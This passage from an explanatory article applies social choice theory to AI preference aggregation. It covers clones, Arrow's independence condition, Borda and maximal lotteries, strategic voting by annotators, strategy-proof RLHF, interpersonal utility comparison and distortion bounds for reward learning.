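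Near-duplicates can cause even larger changes. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that an approximate clone can shift the lottery no matter how close it is to the original. An exact clone, which every participant ranks right next to the original, is harmless because the two share the original's probability.

For example, start with just A and B, so that A wins for certain by 12 to 11. Then add A′, a slightly clearer paraphrase of A:

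| Evaluators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 11 | A′, A, B |
| 1 | A, B, A′ |
| 11 | B, A′, A |

Only one evaluator ranks anything between A and its paraphrase, A′. A still beats B by one vote, but B beats A′ by one vote, and A′ beats A by 21. The maximal lottery therefore selects B with probability 21/23 and A and A′ with probability 1/23 each, although A won before A′ was added.

Other voting rules have this weakness too. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that any rule that uses majority voting for two alternatives can change its result when near-duplicates enter. The problem is particularly serious for language models because they produce paraphrases easily. Developers could merge similar responses first, but they would have to decide which differences matter, since one added word can reverse a piece of medical advice.

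### Giving more than one answer

A system can show several responses instead of drawing one. Multi-winner voting rules choose a small, fixed number of alternatives, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest presenting the winners as bullet points in a single answer. Someone who asks about a disputed policy would then see the main positions together.

Choosing a set still requires a voting rule. If the 23 evaluators may keep two responses, they could choose A and B, which include the first choice of 17 people, more than any other pair. They could instead choose C and B, which have the two highest Borda scores. The first method gives as many people as possible their first choice, while the Borda method selects responses with broad support, even if those responses represent similar views.

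Developers can also preserve annotators' disagreement during training. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight. For every pair of responses, they aim for the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first response to match the share of annotators who prefer it.

The example of the 23 evaluators shows why several reward models can do better than one. Suppose one developer uses a single reward model with the ranking BCA, the ranking closest to the ballots. Another uses three equally weighted models with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

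| Comparison | Evaluators who agree | Single reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 0% | 67% |
| B over C | 57% | 100% | 67% |
| C over A | 65% | 100% | 67% |

Halpern and colleagues add the reward models one at a time, fitting each to the disagreement that the earlier ones don't explain. On four datasets, two to four models were often enough to match annotators' views better than any single reward model could, and the gains leveled off at about six. The method doesn't require identifying the annotators or sorting them into groups, but several people must judge the same pair of responses. Many developers keep only the majority verdict from such judgments.

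The individual reward models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because different populations can produce the same pairwise comparisons. If half the annotators rank the options ABC and half rank them CBA, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them ACB and half BCA, even though B is nobody's favorite in the first population and half the people's favorite in the second.

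Developers can train a separate language model on each reward model, then show all the models' answers, combine the answers into one consensus statement, pick the model that best fits a user's stated preferences, or draw a model at random. Halpern and colleagues think matching annotators' disagreement may be the wrong aim for highly contested topics, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

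A list of views works well when readers can each draw their own conclusions, as with advice or brainstorming, but it doesn't settle a decision that the group has to make together. A university with three draft policies still has to adopt one, and an AI agent asked to handle a refund must either pay it or not. If the system offers a list in these cases, whoever picks from it makes the decision.

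## Letting other alternatives count, and the problem of strategic voting

A group that gives up a complete collective ranking is left with oligarchs, vetoes, frequent ties or lotteries. Social choice theorists commonly hold that a rule based on rankings alone must weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes. People's views of A could then affect whether the group ranks B above C, as they do under plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count.

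### What independence compares

Independence compares two profiles with the same list of alternatives, and lets the collective order of B and C change only if somebody changes how they rank those two. Suppose the nine evaluators who rank BCA come to think better of A and now rank BAC. They still prefer B to C, and the other 14 evaluators haven't changed their minds about anything. The Borda scores change as follows:

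| Ranking of the nine | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| BAC | 29 | 24 | 16 |

C was one point ahead of B and is now eight points behind, so the Borda count violates independence.

People can easily confuse this with what happens when an alternative withdraws, as in Arrow's example of the candidate who dies after the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his own condition for another one, while Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took the opposite view in 1991.

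*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) treats the two ideas as equivalent. It measures how far a rule departs from independence by deleting each candidate in turn and counting how many of the remaining pairs change order. A score of 1 means that none do. On the 23 evaluators' ballots, plurality and the Borda count each score 1/3, while instant runoff and ranked pairs each score 2/3. No rule that decides between two alternatives by majority vote could score 1 on these ballots, because the majorities form a cycle.

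A rule can satisfy independence, though, and still reverse its ranking of B and C when A is withdrawn. For example, a panel might adopt its chair's ranking when there are three drafts and take a majority vote when there are two. For either list, its comparison of B and C depends only on how people rank B and C, so it satisfies independence. But withdrawing A replaces the chair's ranking with a majority vote, which could reverse B and C. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, connects independence to withdrawal by treating a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. This works for the Borda count because an alternative at the bottom of every ballot adds the same number of points to each of the others.

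Independence also allows considerations other than preferences to count. A panel could require a larger majority to approve a response that recommends a drug dose than one that doesn't, and still satisfy independence. A much stricter condition, strong neutrality, would require the same pattern of votes to give the same result for every pair of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with strong neutrality by comparing a transfer of money from a rich man to a poor one with a transfer in the other direction. Each man prefers to have more money, so the pattern of preferences is the same in both cases, but few people would judge the two transfers alike.

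### The case for independence

In 1963, Arrow defended independence by arguing that we can observe how people rank the available alternatives, but not how they rank alternatives that society could never choose. Hansson replied that this argument doesn't support the whole condition. If A, B and C are all on the ballot, people's views of A are just as observable as their views of B and C, yet independence prevents a rule from using their views of A to compare B with C.

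Preventing spoilers is a better reason. Maskin gives an example inspired by the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Trump wins under plurality, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him. Suppose the 25 percent who rank Rubio first move him to last, leaving Kasich first and Trump second. Kasich then has 60 percent of the first places, and almost any reasonable rule would rank him above Trump. Nobody has changed their mind about Kasich and Trump, so a rule that satisfies independence must also rank Kasich above Trump on the original ballots, and Rubio can't spoil the election by dividing Kasich's support.

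Independence would also protect a consultation from manipulation by whoever writes the list of options. If a rule satisfies independence and treats absent alternatives as if everybody ranked them last, nobody can reverse the order of two chatbot policies by adding a third. Under such a rule, the organizer of Dowding's reception could not have moved beer ahead of coffee by adding wine and whisky to the list.

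### The case against it

Mackie argues that defenders of independence use "irrelevant" in two senses. In the 2000 presidential election, it would have been odd to let voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln affect the comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore, since Lincoln wasn't running. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and independence excludes voters' opinions of him from that comparison too. Voters' opinions of an alternative they could have chosen may be useful evidence of how they see the others.

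Sometimes the excluded information is about fairness. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and asks whether an apple and an orange should go from Bob to Ann. Ann is in favor and Bob is against, because each wants more fruit. If neither would want to swap baskets now, that is a reason to leave the fruit where it is. If Ann would rather have Bob's basket now, but neither would want to swap after the transfer, that is a reason to make the transfer. To tell these cases apart, we have to know what Ann and Bob think of a third arrangement, in which they trade baskets, but independence doesn't let us use that information. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, under which a rule may also consider which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of the two it is comparing.

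*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) discusses another compromise, called independence of irrelevant defeats. It allows A's and B's results against other candidates to matter, but not how those other candidates do against each other. If A wins and only the margin between C and D changes, B can't become the winner. The condition has no effect with three candidates, because every pair then includes A or B. The Borda count satisfies it, since the margin between C and D doesn't affect the scores of A and B.

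### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin thinks independence is stronger than it has to be to prevent spoilers, and that it throws away evidence about how strongly people feel. Suppose someone values three responses at 10, 6 and 0. The gap between the best and the worst is 10, while the gaps between neighbors are only 4 and 6. If we see only rankings, and have no reason to expect any particular response to get the high or low values, we should expect a larger gap between two responses when a third stands between them. With $u$ for how much a person values a response and $E$ for an average, this means:

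$$E\big[\,|u(x)-u(y)| \;\big|\; z \text{ between } x \text{ and } y\,\big] \;>\; E\big[\,|u(x)-u(y)| \;\big|\; z \text{ not between them}\,\big]$$

His modified condition lets a rule use this evidence. The rule must rank two alternatives the same way in two profiles only if each person ranks them in the same order, with the same number of other alternatives between them, in both profiles.

The nine evaluators who move from BCA to BAC put A between B and C, which suggests that they now prefer B to C more strongly, so the modified condition allows the Borda count to reverse the collective order of B and C. Plurality still fails the condition in the primary example. No ballot ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the change, so the condition requires the collective order of Kasich and Trump to stay the same. The condition rules out instant runoff for a similar reason.

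Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition, unrestricted domain and several milder requirements. Three of these (anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness) extend May's conditions for majority voting. Another, ranking consistency, requires that if separate groups all produce the same collective ranking without ties, its top alternative also comes first when the groups vote together. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tie can mark the boundary between profiles where x ranks above y and profiles where y ranks above x.

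A special case shows where Borda's points come from. Suppose people can hold only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and a third of them hold each. If the rule put A above B, we could relabel A as B, B as C and C as A. This would only change which people hold which rankings, so by neutrality and anonymity the rule would also have to put B above C. Relabelling again would put C above A and produce a cycle. Putting B above A would also produce a cycle, so A and B must tie.

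The rankings ABC and CAB both put A directly above B, so under the modified condition they count the same when comparing A with B. A and B therefore tie whenever exactly a third of people rank BCA, no matter how the rest split between ABC and CAB. By positive responsiveness, A wins if fewer than a third rank BCA, and B wins if more do. Each BCA ballot offsets two ABC or CAB ballots. The Borda count gives the ballots the same weights, since BCA puts B two points ahead of A, while ABC and CAB each put A one point ahead of B.

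The general theorem depends heavily on ranking consistency. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, but are far from the Borda count. Maskin's proof also assumes infinitely many voters who are never indifferent, and he leaves open whether it extends to finite groups.

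Rankings are also weak evidence of how strongly someone prefers one response to another. An evaluator who ranks CAB might hardly care which response wins, while one who ranks CBA might think B is dangerous. The modified condition treats the first as having the stronger preference for C over B, because A comes between them. That inference may be reasonable on average for a rule chosen long before anyone knows the alternatives. It is less convincing when a developer chooses the responses, since adding a few near-copies of A could make the gap between C and B look much larger.

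People willing to relax independence still disagree about whether to use the Borda count. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) describes a long debate between Donald Saari, who defends Borda, and Mathias Risse, who defends Copeland's rule. Copeland's rule follows majorities, ranking alternatives by how many others they beat head to head, while Borda rewards compromise. For the 23 evaluators, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie because each response beats one other.

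### Burying a rival

If views of A can affect the comparison of B and C, people may be able to change that comparison by misreporting what they think of A. The nine evaluators who moved from BCA to BAC may have sincerely changed their minds, or they may have seen that C was about to beat their favorite by one point and moved C to the bottom of their ballots to stop it, a tactic known as burying. The table shows what happens if some of the nine bury C and ties go to the response that comes first in the alphabet.

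| BCA evaluators who report BAC | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| 1 | 21 | 24 | 24 | B |
| 3 | 23 | 24 | 22 | B |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 21 | A |
| 9 | 29 | 24 | 16 | A |

One evaluator acting alone can make B win, but if four or more try the same thing, they elect A, which all of them rank last.

When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that he intended his method for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed similar methods centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and strip themselves of all sins. Iain McLean argues instead that voting rules should satisfy independence because dropping it makes them so easy to manipulate.

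Other familiar rules can also reward strategic voting. Under plurality, B beats A by nine first places to eight. If one evaluator who ranks CAB votes for A instead of C, A ties with B and wins the tie-break. This evaluator prefers A to B, so they get a better result by voting falsely.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem affects nearly every voting rule. Suppose a rule accepts every possible profile, always picks exactly one winner, never uses chance and allows at least three alternatives to win. If the rule is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, it must have a dictator, whose favorite among the possible winners always wins.

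One proof turns a strategy-proof rule into a collective ranking and then applies Arrow's theorem. It assumes that the rule never chooses an alternative if everyone prefers the same other alternative to it. To compare B and C, the proof moves both to the top of every ballot, keeping each person's order between them, and checks which one the rule picks. Suppose that rearranging the lower alternatives on one person's ballot changes the winner from B to C. If that person prefers B, they would gain by submitting the old ballot when the new one is true. If they prefer C, they would gain by submitting the new ballot when the old one is true. Neither can happen under a strategy-proof rule, so the winner depends only on how each person ranks B and C, which is Arrow's independence condition. The comparisons can also be shown to form a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies weak Pareto, so by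 Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

The theorem shows only that for some set of ballots, somebody could gain by voting strategically. To benefit from burying C, an evaluator must know the other ballots almost exactly and be confident that few others will do the same. Organizers can make manipulation harder by keeping the ballots secret until voting ends, but they can't always stop people from guessing how others will vote.

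Relaxing any of the theorem's assumptions also allows exceptions. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof. Other strategy-proof rules exist if people's preferences follow a single scale or if the rules can use chance.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three evaluators each score a response from 0 to 10, and each wants the final score to be close to their own opinion. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If the first evaluator reports 0, the average falls to 4, which that evaluator prefers. If the final score is the median, it is 6 either way, so the first evaluator gains nothing by reporting 0.

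Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use a general result that helps explain the difference in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Under a strategy-proof rule, other people's reports determine a menu of possible outcomes, and each participant gets their favorite item from it by telling the truth. If the other two scores are 2 and 8, the median lets the third evaluator choose any result from 2 to 8, and an honest 3 produces a 3. If both other scores are 6, the menu contains only 6. With the average, two scores of 6 leave a menu from 4 to about 7.3. An honest 3 then produces a 5, although 4 is on the menu and closer to what the evaluator wants.

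In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed how to build a family of strategy-proof rules by adding fixed "phantom" scores before taking the median. The phantoms let a designer favor caution or generosity without giving anyone a reason to lie. For three evaluators, a designer can add two phantoms. If one is 0 and the other is 10, the result is the ordinary median of the real scores. If both are 0, the result is the lowest real score, which could suit a safety rating where one serious objection should be enough. If both are 10, the result is the highest real score.

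These guarantees cover the choice of a single score, when people have single-peaked preferences about it. They don't cover a contest between responses. Suppose the response with the higher median wins, and three evaluators give these honest scores:

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A wins, although evaluator 1 prefers B. If evaluator 1 lowers A's score from 6 to 0, A's median falls to 4 and B wins.

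A group that has to choose several settings for a chatbot, such as how cautious and how friendly it is, can take the median of people's preferred values for each one. This remains strategy-proof if people's views about one setting don't depend on the others. But someone might think a cautious chatbot needs to be especially friendly. Kim Border and James Jordan proved that if views can depend on each other in this way, even slightly, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous choices has a dictator.

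### Drawing a ballot at random

A random dictatorship draws one ballot by lot, and the first choice on that ballot wins. If each of the 23 evaluators' ballots is equally likely to be drawn, the rule treats the evaluators equally, and A wins with probability 8/23, B with 9/23 and C with 6/23. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then an honest ballot gets its owner's first choice.

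In 1977, Gibbard proved that if there are at least three alternatives and people can have any preferences, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that use chance and respect unanimity. A random dictatorship may give different people's ballots different chances of being drawn. Maximal lotteries respect unanimity but aren't random dictatorships, so they can't be strategy-proof in general.

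A random dictatorship is bad at finding compromises. If half the evaluators love A and hate B, the other half love B and hate A, and all of them rank C a close second, C has no chance of winning.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

Annotators, the people who compare a chatbot's answers, have a reason to lie only if they care how the model turns out and have some idea how the developer will use their choices. A contractor paid per comparison may not care, but a member of a political campaign might. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, so developers should design data collection with incentives in mind. Common training methods can also act like a Borda count, which annotators can manipulate.

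Developers could pay people in ways that reward honesty, or give more weight to those who have been reliable before. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing methods for adjusting these weights largely assume that workers are honest. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) say that payments are often impractical and look for a training method that works without them.

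In their first example of manipulation, responses differ in two features, detail and warmth. Response A has ½ of each, while response B has ¾ detail and no warmth. Evaluator 1 cares only about detail and evaluator 2 only about warmth. The developer estimates how much each evaluator values each feature, then picks the response with the highest total value.

| Evaluator 1's report | Total for A | Total for B | Choice | Evaluator 1's real benefit |
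|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | 1 | ¾ | A | ½ |
| Likes detail, dislikes warmth | ½ | ¾ | B | ¾ |

Evaluator 1 gets a better result by pretending to dislike warmth, which leaves evaluator 2 with nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic evaluator can do almost unlimited damage to one recent method of this kind by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

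A proof based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, without further assumptions, a strategy-proof training method with $k$ evaluators can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit. With 23 evaluators, that is about 4 percent. The loss can be this large because the method might always follow one evaluator when the other 22 all want something else, or always choose between the same two responses when everyone finds both almost worthless.

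Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore also assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior independently. Their method first estimates each evaluator's weights from that person's comparisons, along with a range of uncertainty. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. Evaluators can still gain from misreporting, but the limit on that gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons from each person, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The comparisons also have to cover the full range of possible behavior, since a false report could push the model in any direction.

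With $d$ features, the method falls short of the best possible average benefit by at most an amount that grows in line with

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants, smaller factors and a measure of how well the data cover the best behavior. More evaluators reduce the first term, because the median of their weights gets closer to the average. But they increase the second, so doubling the number of evaluators requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term the same. In a small group, the median can also ignore an intense minority. If three people's weights for content warnings are 0, 0 and 10, the median is 0.

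Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices. They assume that a fixed list of features captures people's preferences, that the training questions resemble those the model will face in use, and that evaluators choose consistently. If the model picks between answers with the probabilities it has learned, its expected benefit to each person is the same as if it followed the choice of one evaluator, drawn at random for each question. Each comparison records only which answer a person prefers, so evaluators cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it, and the procedure is strategy-proof.

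The two papers study different procedures. Kleine Buening and colleagues criticize methods that estimate how much each person values each feature and then look for the best behavior overall, which rewards exaggeration. They also allow for errors in estimating preferences from limited data, while Wojtowicz and colleagues mostly set such errors aside. The favorable result doesn't cover a developer who trains a model to give the highest-scoring answer every time. A small change in the scores could then change the model's answer, and evaluators would again have a reason to misreport.

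A random dictatorship can also waste much of the possible benefit. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to each of 99 people and nothing to the hundredth, while answer B is worth 1,000 to the hundredth person and nothing to anyone else. Letting a randomly drawn person choose gives an expected total of about 108, while choosing B gives 1,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses have no limit in the worst case, but they found only limited losses in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered rather than which option was better.

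To avoid the loss in the example, a developer would have to ask people how much they care. Maskin warns that asking this gives people a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two alternatives and majority voting would be strategy-proof.

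## Using strength of preference as well as rankings

Arrow thought that information about how much people care would be useless even if everyone reported it honestly. Economists use "utility" to mean how much someone values an outcome, and Arrow wrote in *Social Choice and Individual Values* that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. In his view, if one evaluator prefers response A to B and another prefers B to A, there is no way to say how strong the first preference must be to outweigh the second.

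In 1970, Amartya Sen replaced each person's ranking with a list of numbers, one for each alternative. If only the order of the numbers matters, a rule must give the same result for any two lists with the same order, as in Arrow's framework. Sen then let the size of the numbers matter too, to see when the impossibility disappeared. He found that measuring each person's preferences more precisely is not enough, and that the numbers must also be comparable between people.

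### What has to be comparable

Suppose two evaluators value two responses as follows:

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

A has the higher total, but B is better for whoever ends up worse off.

In the first case, we can measure each person's utility but can't compare utilities between people. Each evaluator's numbers are then like temperatures, with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Multiplying all of evaluator 2's numbers by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent.

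| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 23 | 3 |

Now B has the higher total and A has the higher minimum. Both tables describe the same two people, so a rule that must give the same result for both tables can't rely on totals or minimums.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds in this case. Independence requires the rule to compare A with B using only how much people value those two responses, so each person supplies just two numbers. Changing the zero and unit of a person's scale can turn 6 and 3 into any other pair in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the order, and Arrow's proof applies again. We could measure each person's gap between A and B against their rating of a third response, but independence rules that out.

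Next, suppose a unit means the same for every evaluator, but each evaluator's zero point is still arbitrary. We may then add ten to all of evaluator 2's numbers, but not multiply them.

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

A still leads by two in total, because choosing A over B still gives evaluator 1 three more units and evaluator 2 one fewer. The total therefore gives a consistent ranking, and it meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for utilities. In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that, with this information, adding up utilities is the only rule that meets unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence, treats everyone equally, and favors any change that helps someone and hurts nobody. Ranking by the minimum utility doesn't work here, because it put B first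 before and now puts A first.

Finally, suppose we can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Then we can replace the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with any others in the same order, such as 1, 5, 6 and 7.

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

Comparing minimums still favors B, as in the first table, but comparing totals now favors B instead of A. A group with this information can't add utilities, but it can choose the option that is best for the worst-off person, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle.

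Sen also argued that rough comparisons are often enough. In the first table, A keeps the higher total unless one of evaluator 2's units is worth more than three of evaluator 1's. A developer who is confident that one of evaluator 2's units is worth between half and two of evaluator 1's can choose A without knowing the exact exchange rate.

### Grades and approval

People may find it easier to grade responses as "good" or "poor" than to put numbers on them. Grades give more information than a ranking, which doesn't show whether someone who prefers A to B thinks both are good or both are poor. However, grades don't measure how much better one response is than another.

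The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that this extra information offers a way around Arrow's theorem. The simplest version ranks alternatives by their median grade. Here are three evaluators whose rankings form Condorcet's cycle:

| Evaluator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| 2 | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
| 3 | Acceptable | Poor | Good |
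| Median | Acceptable | Good | Poor |

The result is B, A, C, although two of the three evaluators prefer A to B. This rule compares A and B using only their grades, so it satisfies a version of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, for an odd number of people, median grading also meets Arrow's other conditions when we restate them for grades. Arrow accepted the point late in life. In a 2012 interview, he said that letting voters call candidates good or bad "changes the nature of voting".

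The method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade, so it faces Sen's comparability problem with words instead of numbers. Balinski and Laraki say that voters need a "common language". Suppose evaluator 1 thinks just as well of B and C as before but grades more harshly, calling B poor and C terrible. The median grade for B then falls to poor, and A wins. The philosopher Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if people's standards can differ widely enough, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

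Approval voting uses two grades, and the alternative with the most approvals wins. We can't tell from the 23 evaluators' rankings which responses they would approve. If they all approve only their first choice, B wins with nine approvals. If they all approve their top two, C wins with 19. If the four who rank CAB approve both C and A, and everyone else approves only their first choice, A wins with 12. The developer could reduce this uncertainty by defining approval concretely, for example as "I would be comfortable if the chatbot sent this to a member of my family", though evaluators would still interpret it differently.

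### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up utilities. He measured strength of preference through gambles. Suppose an evaluator prefers response A to B and B to C, and would be equally happy with B for certain or a gamble with an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of C. If A is worth 1 and C 0, then B is worth 0.8.

Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. He assumed that the group's preferences work this way too, and that if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility $W$ must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

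$$W(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The assumption about indifference means that the group's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two responses gives each person the average of their utilities for the two responses, and it must also give the group the average of its utilities for them. The formula for group utility must therefore give the same result whether the individual utilities are averaged before it is applied or its results are averaged afterwards, and only weighted sums (plus a constant) do that.

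The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A group that gave one evaluator a weight of 1,000 and everyone else a weight of 1 would satisfy its conditions. To justify equal weights, we have to say when two people's utilities are on the same scale, which is the comparison Arrow thought meaningless. One convention sets each person's favorite response at 1 and least favorite at 0. But if someone comes to like their least favorite response even less, the gaps between their utilities for the other responses shrink, so this convention violates independence.

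Critics have also questioned Harsanyi's assumption that groups should rank gambles by expected utility. Peter Diamond gave the best-known objection in 1967. Suppose two patients equally need a single dose of medicine, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. Under Harsanyi's assumption, the group must also be indifferent between giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin, although many people think the coin toss is fairer. Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles may reflect people's attitudes to risk rather than how much they would benefit.

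### What AI feedback leaves out

Developers who train models on human comparisons usually record only which response somebody preferred. In principle, these choices could reveal strength of preference, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are the values one person puts on two responses, a common assumption is:

$$P(\text{chooses } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

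This is the formula behind reward models, applied to one person at a time. The parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose the response they value more. They choose almost at random when $\beta$ is close to zero, and nearly always choose that response when $\beta$ is large, even if they value it only slightly more.

If one person answered the same question many times, a developer could work out the gap between the two values from the share of answers favoring A. But developers typically collect a few answers from each of many people and pool them. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and the population contains two groups:

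| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.59 | 0 | 95% |
| 75% | 0 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.09 | 50% |

A wins exactly half the comparisons, although its average value is more than one and a half times B's. This happens because the smaller group feels almost five times as strongly as the larger one, but its chance of choosing A is only three times as far from 50 percent as the larger group's. If everyone's values for A and B were swapped, A would still win half the comparisons, but B would have the higher average value. Developers could never distinguish the two populations by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that developers can't learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

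### How much value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how costly this missing information can be. They define a method's distortion by comparing its result with the best one available, in whichever population makes the method look worst:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest possible average value}}{\text{average value the method achieves}}$$

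A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the value they could have had. Values run from 0 to 1, and the method has as many comparisons as it needs. With one comparison per person and a large number of responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The proof uses a more extreme version of the population in the table. A minority values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the majority gives a tiny value to every response except the special one. If the groups have the right sizes, every response wins half its comparisons, so a method that uses only comparisons can't identify the special one better than chance.

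Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. They choose a response at random, with probabilities that no other lottery can beat on average. For reward learning without the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the bound.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for reward learning |
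|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better response doesn't reveal how much better it is. The true worst case for reward learning may be lower than the value in the last column, but for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, or twice the worst case for maximal lotteries.

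When the model must stay close to its starting point, maximal lotteries keep the same guarantee, but the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve a response C that the starting model almost never gives, so the scores of A and B depend mainly on how well each does against C. The large majority finds A somewhat useful and B worthless, but a tiny minority loves B, which is enough to give B a slightly better record. Training can't move the model far enough to give C often, so the model learns to favor B, although A is worth far more on average.

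In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model tends to give. If the two match, reward learning with a cap on extreme scores has a distortion that grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as the best possible bound does. This weakens the case for abandoning reward models, because a developer could avoid much of the danger by collecting comparisons between responses that the starting model produces.

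A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the information a chatbot has about its users to give different groups different lotteries. Their method eventually achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same lottery. If nearly everybody in a group has the same favorite, the group's distortion can approach 1.

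### Asking annotators for more

Developers could also collect better information by asking people to choose the best of three responses rather than the better of two. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA, and another is split evenly between ACB and BCA. Every pairwise comparison is tied in both populations, but only people in the second ever choose B as the best of the three.

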